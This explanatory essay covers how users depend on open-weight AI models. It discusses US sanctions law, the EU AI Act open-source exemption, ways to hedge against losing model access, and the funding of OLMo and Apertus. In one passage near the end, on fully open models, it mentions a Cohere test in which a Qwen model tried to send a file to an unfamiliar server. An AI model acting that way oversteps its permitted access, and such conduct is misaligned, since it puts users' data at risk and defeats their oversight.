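The ICTS rules and most sanctions depend on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Congress, with films, books and news in mind, amended the act so that the president can't use it to stop imports or exports of "information or informational materials", in any format and whether or not anyone pays.

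Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official who specialises in such controls, has argued that a court might treat downloading an open model as an exempt transfer of information. In the simplest case, an American company copies a public file, runs it on its own computers and never deals with the developer. The ICTS rules cover the "use" of foreign technology as well as its purchase, but a regulation can't override a limit in the law that authorises it.

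Court rulings on TikTok offer some support for this argument. In 2020 federal judges blocked the Trump administration's attempt to ban the app under the emergency powers law, partly because the ban would have restricted the exchange of videos and other information. But unlike the material on TikTok, which people read or watch, model weights are useful mainly because a computer can run them. The government could reasonably argue that weights are closer to a machine than to a book, and no court appears to have ruled on that question.

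A K3 hosting agreement is much easier to block. A host such as Amazon would have a contract with a Chinese company, would probably pay it a share of revenue, and might receive technical help. Payment alone doesn't remove the exemption, since the law also protects commercial sales of information, but a continuing business relationship looks much less like buying a finished book.

If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, Amazon could no longer make or carry out an agreement with Moonshot to host K3, and hosting it without one would break the licence. A provider too small to need an agreement would have a better argument for continuing to host it. The sanction could remove K3 from the largest American clouds while leaving it on much smaller ones. Moonshot added the hosting clause to earn money, but the clause also gave the American government an easier way to restrict K3.

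Congress could avoid the limits of the emergency law by passing a new one. It did this with TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. A law against Chinese model weights would still face a free-speech challenge, and it would be hard to enforce against someone running a compressed model at home. It would be much more effective against banks and cloud companies, whose lawyers might tell them to stop using the models before any court ruled.

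### Two hosted models switched off for 19 days

The American government acted much faster against closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access on 1 July. An executive order issued that June called for a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

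The government could cut off access to Fable 5 with an order to one company, Anthropic, because the model's weights weren't public. A law firm that had built its contract review on Fable 5 had to use another model for 19 days or stop work. To cut off K3, the government would have had to deal with every provider that hosted the model and everyone with a private copy, including many outside the United States.

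These events give people who worry about dependence a reason to prefer open weights, but they also give people who worry about misuse a reason to keep dangerous models closed, because the government could withdraw the models, examine the problem and restore them. Which reason matters more depends on how dangerous the model is and how much its users would lose while it is withdrawn.

It is less clear whether the government could stop an American company from publishing weights. Export rules generally don't cover software or technology once it is public, so the government would have to act before the release. The company could then argue that the government was restricting its speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker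 for weights, because nobody can read an idea directly from billions of numbers.

### The European exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the models. Article 53 exempts a developer from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. The developer must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

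The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of China's proposed threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token of text. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach the European threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, so a large developer could easily use that much. A developer can contest the presumption, but the exemption is mostly useful for smaller models.

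In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which licences and ways of earning money are compatible with the exemption:

| Condition or source of income | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Users must share modified versions on similar terms | Yes |
| Only research or other non-commercial use is allowed | No |
| Products above a certain number of users need permission | No |
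| Some commercial uses need a separate licence | No |
| Users must avoid applications that seriously endanger safety or basic rights | Yes, if the limits are proportionate and treat users equally |
| The developer sells optional support or extra features | Yes, if the model works without them |
| Users must buy support or maintenance to use the model | No |
| People can get the model only from a site that charges them or shows advertisements | No |

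Kimi K3 and Llama would fail the licence test because their licences require some large companies to get separate permission. A model under Apache 2.0 would pass even if its developer also sold a hosted version, as long as people could still download and use the weights for free.

The exemption therefore rewards permissive licences more than full disclosure. A developer could publish all its training data and code and still not qualify because it charged large hosting providers, while another could qualify by releasing its weights under Apache 2.0 and publishing only the required summary of its data. A developer that wanted only the exemption would have no reason to publish its dataset. Economists expect developers to stop at this kind of point when a rule sets a minimum level of openness.

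The reward is also fairly small. Suppose the exemption would save a developer $1 million a year in paperwork, and a clause like Moonshot's would bring in $20 million from hosting providers. The developer would do better to keep the clause and do the paperwork. The same saving could matter a good deal to a university or a small company with no hosting income to lose.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also ask a developer to limit a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer could comply within hours for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it could only close its download page and stop offering the model to Europeans.

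## What can users do to limit their dependence?

Users can prepare for a developer to stop publishing models, though they can't prevent it. Saving a copy of the weights takes an afternoon, while building on a fully open model can mean accepting worse results every day. The table lists the main measures, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Measure | Loss it covers | Loss it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
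| Verified copies of the weights, code and licence | A removed download | Hosted access, for users who can't run the model |
| An irrevocable licence | The right to use the model | Stricter terms on the next version |
| Data and tests that work with any model | Part of the cost of any switch | A shortage of suitable models to switch to |
| Several hosting providers | One provider dropping the model or raising its price | An order or licence dispute that affects every provider |
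| A second model in regular use | The end of one model family | Several developers closing their models at once |
| A contract for notice and support | Sudden closure and unrepaired faults | A supplier's bankruptcy or a government order |
| A fully open model | The inability to change and repeat earlier training | A lack of money to train a successor |

The order of this list can change. Choosing a model with an irrevocable licence requires no sacrifice if the best model for the job already has one, but it could require the biggest sacrifice on the list if the user has to settle for a much weaker model.

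### Copies, licences and tests

Users can keep their own copy of a model's weights. Those of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. A user should also save the software that runs the model, the file that splits text into tokens, and the licence in force on the day of the download. After Microsoft removed the code for VibeVoice, the remaining weights were of little use. A saved model is incomplete if it fetches even one file from the internet when it starts, so it is worth testing the copy once a year on a disconnected machine.

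A checksum is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the string. Someone who records the official checksums while the download page is still up can later use them to verify a volunteer's copy. Anyone who recorded them for Microsoft's Mage-Flow could check whether the surviving copy is unaltered.

Users should read the licence even when a developer discloses a lot. Nvidia offers the weights and datasets of its Nemotron 3 Super model for free. But *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports that users lose their rights if they remove the model's safety guardrails without replacing them, or if they sue Nvidia over patents or copyright. A newspaper that might sue Nvidia over its articles would be legally safer with gpt-oss, which OpenAI released under the Apache 2.0 licence, though without the training data.

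Users can also keep their training data reusable with other models, though this takes staff time. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on marked contracts can store them in a plain format, with its lawyers' own answers. If it stores a model's answers instead, the next model may learn the same mistakes, and some licences restrict training on a model's outputs.

The firm also needs enough test contracts to tell two models apart. If a model gets 90 of 100 contracts right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 84 to 96 percent. If it gets 900 of 1,000 right, the range narrows to about 88 to 92 percent. A firm with only 100 test contracts could easily choose the worse of two similar models.

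### Other providers, other models and contracts

Adding a second hosting provider usually takes little work because it runs the same weights. The firm should still send its test questions to both, since one provider may use a more heavily compressed copy.

Adding a second provider protects a firm much less when the same event could affect both. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a provider drops a model for its own reasons, and another 5 percent chance that sanctions or a licence dispute force every provider to drop it. A firm with one provider has a 9.8 percent chance of losing access. A second provider reduces this to 5.2 percent, but a third reduces it only to 5.0 percent. For K3, the shared risk is probably large, because most large providers need Moonshot's agreement.

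A second model protects against some of those shared risks. A company could send 5 percent of its real work to the second model, so that its staff learn how it behaves before they need it. *Latest open artifacts (#22)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that more organisations now publish models than in 2025, when a handful of mostly Chinese developers dominated. The company still has to check where its second model came from. For example, Cursor's Composer 2 would be a poor backup for Kimi K2.5, because Cursor built it from K2.5.

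A contract can give a firm six months' notice, security fixes and a promise that the provider won't replace the model without asking. But providers often limit their liability to a year's fees. If the firm pays $100,000 a year and a forced switch costs $500,000, compensation would cover at most a fifth of the loss. A right to keep running the old version at the firm's own expense could be worth more than that compensation.

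A very rich user can buy the developer, as the data company Databricks did with MosaicML in 2023. In Xu and colleagues' game, a merger raises the companies' joint profit when experience with a model makes it much easier to keep using. When experience helps little, the merger can lower their joint profit, because it commits the buyer to the developer's model when a rival's might be cheaper to adapt.

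### When does preparation pay?

Suppose a forced switch costs an unprepared company $500,000 and a prepared one $200,000. Staying prepared costs $60,000 a year, mostly for staff who maintain the tests and the second model. Preparation saves $300,000 when a switch happens, so if p is the chance of a forced switch in a given year, preparation pays when

300,000p > 60,000

The company should therefore prepare if p is above 20 percent. At 10 percent, the company loses an average of $30,000 a year by preparing, and at 30 percent it gains $30,000.

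The company can also buy only part of the preparation. Suppose good data and tests cost $15,000 a year and reduce the cost of a switch from $500,000 to $300,000. They pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a switch is above 7.5 percent. Running a second model costs the other $45,000 a year and reduces the cost of a switch by only another $100,000, so it pays for itself only if the chance is above 45 percent. A company that faces a 30 percent chance would gain from the full package, but it would gain more from the data and tests alone.

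The answer also changes when skills carry over between models:

| What carries over | Unprepared switch | Prepared switch | Preparation per year | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | $500,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 | 20% |
| Half the work, for everyone | $250,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | 40% |
| Half the work, and preparation also costs half as much | $250,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 | 20% |
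| Four-fifths of the work, for everyone | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | Never |
| Extra work, but only for companies that prepared | $500,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | 15% |

How much a company gains by preparing to switch models depends on the skills its staff learn. General skills, such as writing clear instructions, make switching easier for every company, so preparation is less valuable. Preparation is more valuable if the skills are useful only to a company with well-organised data and tests. The company can find out which kind its staff have learned by asking a small team to adapt a rival developer's model for a week and recording what the team reuses.

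Nobody seems to have measured how often companies have to switch. A firm that runs an Apache-licensed model on its own server may have a very low risk of having to, while one that uses a hosting provider can look up how long that provider has kept similar models available. The calculation also leaves out lost sales. If an unprepared company would lose another $200,000 in business while it switched, preparing would be worth the money if the chance of having to switch were above 12 percent. A small company that couldn't survive a $500,000 bill might reasonably prepare at an even lower risk, just as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim.

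Preparing to switch suppliers can help a company even if it never does, because a supplier has less power to raise its price when it knows the customer can leave.

### OLMo and Apertus as fallbacks

Fully open models are the main way around the "dead end" problem, because users have the data and code to change earlier training steps. The two best-known projects are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative. Both are useful backups, but neither can replace a leading open-weight model on hard tasks.

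Ai2 released OLMo 3 in November 2025 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced version 3.1 three weeks later. At launch, Nathan Lambert, who led OLMo's post-training, wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that the larger version was the best base model of its size. When he left in June 2026, however, he described OLMo in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* as "obviously being far from the frontier in performance", even among models of similar size, and said that fully open post-training recipes were falling further behind. He gave no scores, but he had little reason to criticize his own work unfairly.

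Ai2 still publishes a lot, though much of it is for researchers. In October 2026 it released OLMo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. In November it released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes them as built for research and experimentation. Ai2 included checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can go back to an earlier point and try a different training recipe. Models this small give little direct help to a company that wants a better general assistant.

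Apertus is larger, with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and is released under the Apache 2.0 license. The July 2026 version, Apertus 1.5, added image input and reasoning. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page calls the models competitive with top open models of the same size. But Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reported that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness, although it had passed four million downloads and was being put to practical use. Both could be true, because the leading open-weight models are much larger. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as the largest Apertus.

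Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of OLMo, Apertus and the newest leading open-weight models. On a podcast carried by radio.dk in December 2026, Lambert estimated that Chinese open-weight models had usually been four to six months behind the best closed models, and American open-weight models eight to nine months behind. He thought a new American release had cut the American gap to about six months. OLMo is well behind the best American open-weight models, so it must be further behind the best closed models than they are.

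A smaller model is easier to keep running, however. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo takes up about 64 gigabytes at its usual precision, and the larger Apertus model takes up about 70 when compressed to eight bits per weight. Either fits on one Nvidia H200 chip, whereas K3 needs two servers. A fine-tuned Apertus might be good enough for a law firm that sorts contracts, but probably not for a start-up that sells a coding agent.

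Fully open models are also easier to investigate. Ai2 credits its open releases with helping outside researchers find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. If OLMo tried to send a file to an unfamiliar server, as the Qwen model did in Cohere's test, its users could search the training data for the server's address.

A company can replace proprietary models in stages. Lin and colleagues expect early versions of their search system to be hybrids, in which a proprietary model plans the work and hands the searches to fully open models. Their definition of "fully open and sovereign" requires every artifact and training step behind a model to be public, but they trace no further back than widely used datasets. Microsoft offers one of these datasets, MS MARCO, for non-commercial research only, so a business might need different data to rebuild the model safely.

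### Who pays for fully open models?

Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who founded Ai2, paid for its early work, and his estate later took over. Ai2's largest supporter is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under instructions Allen left. The fund is replacing general yearly support with grants for specific proposals and will probably favour applied work over building foundation models, according to people quoted in GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. A spokesperson said the fund was still developing its strategies and that Ai2's mission was unchanged.

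The researchers Microsoft hired included Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo. Ai2's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is also funding applied work at Ai2, giving it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change.

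Open models still have one large source of money. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page describes a combined $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for fully open scientific models. The award averages about $30 million a year over five years, while a single leading system can cost hundreds of millions.

Nvidia's support could also change. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 (CBS News' *Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rival companies*). Lambert, in *Interconnects*, called this a major setback for American open models, but thought Nvidia still had a financial reason to support them, because if a few customers controlled AI, they could design their own chips and buy fewer from Nvidia. Users of OLMo therefore depend partly on Nvidia's commercial strategy, even though they can use the model without its permission. Nvidia is also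 buying Hugging Face, where most people download OLMo, so users have another reason to keep a copy elsewhere.

Apertus comes from two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre, so it depends mostly on public budgets, with the telecom company Swisscom as a strategic partner. Commercial developers routinely collect information about their users, but Apertus's developers receive none from people who run the model privately. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, will pass on feedback that people volunteer through its Lumo assistant, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

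Users therefore depend on the funding, but this dependence is milder than relying on a developer that publishes only weights. If Ai2 ran out of money, a university could continue from its data, code and checkpoints, but it would need funding and people who knew how to use them. OLMo and Apertus have different funders in different countries, so a company that can use either is less likely to lose both.

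### What developers and public bodies could offer

Developers can promise not to revoke a licence by choosing Apache 2.0, as Google did for Gemma 4 and OpenAI did for gpt-oss. A company that wants its own terms could at least give users time to correct a breach. In 2017 Red Hat, IBM, Google and Facebook (now Meta) promised this to people who broke certain free-software licences, usually allowing 30 days after a first notice. Neither Google nor Meta included a similar promise in its own terms for Gemma or Llama. The strongest objection to an irrevocable licence is that the developer can't end a harmful user's rights. This matters mainly for companies that obey the law but do something the developer considers harmful, since someone planning a crime is unlikely to stop when a licence ends.

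Notice periods are common for closed models, and OpenAI normally gives six months. Hosting providers would pay more to offer the same notice for large open-weight models. At $3 an hour per chip, keeping K3 on two servers for an extra six months would cost about $210,000, even if only a few customers still used it. Providers that had to promise this might offer fewer models, or they could let the remaining customers pay for the servers. Any promise would need an exception for dangerous faults, which a provider could abuse if the exception were vague.

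No major developer appears to have promised to publish its training data after a delay. Some software companies make a similar promise about rights to their code. Each version of HashiCorp's Terraform released under its stricter licence becomes open source after four years. A model that old would be nearly useless for most work, so an AI developer would need a much shorter delay. Elon Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would open Grok 3 in about six months, but Grok-1 and Grok-2.5 are still the only Grok language models whose weights are known to be public. Developers could keep a promise about weights if they wanted to, but a delay wouldn't remove the main objection to publishing data, because copyright lasts for decades and medical records stay private after a model trained on them is obsolete.

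A developer could also deposit artifacts with a third party, which would release them if the developer broke a promise or went bankrupt. Companies have long used such arrangements, known as escrow, for source code. In 1998 the Norwegian company Trolltech signed an agreement that lets a foundation publish Qt, its toolkit for building windows and menus, under a very permissive licence if the owner stops releasing a free edition. The agreement has remained in force through several changes of owner.

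No large AI developer is known to have made a similar agreement. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it keeps them itself, so its customers gain no access. The strongest objection to depositing an unreleased flagship model is that attackers would have another copy to steal. Depositing training data carries less risk of misuse, though the third party might have no legal right to publish it. It would be safest to start with training code, settings and records of what the developer filtered out, which would help a successor project without disclosing anyone's books or medical history.

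Public funding already supports open models in several places. The European Union's AI Factories give companies and researchers access to computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier has called for Canada to build public AI. The head of the National Science Foundation justified the American award partly as "securing U.S. global leadership", in a statement that Ai2 published. A government with that aim might lose interest in funding open models if they helped foreign competitors as much as American companies.

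Hilf's doubt about whether a non-profit should try to keep up with the largest companies is also the strongest objection to public funding. A government could spend $250 million on a training run and get a model that few people want a year later. Paying companies to use commercial models would be cheaper at first. In Xu and colleagues' game, a small subsidy can help everyone if it leads the developer to open its model fully, but subsidies can also backfire if the developer raises its fee.

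Countries could share the cost instead. In September 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative held a summit on global collaboration for builders of open-source language models. If ten governments each contributed $30 million a year, about what Ai2's award provides, they could pay for one large training run a year. They would have to agree on the model's data, languages and safety rules, and on who could stop its release. But no single government could end the project just by withdrawing its money.
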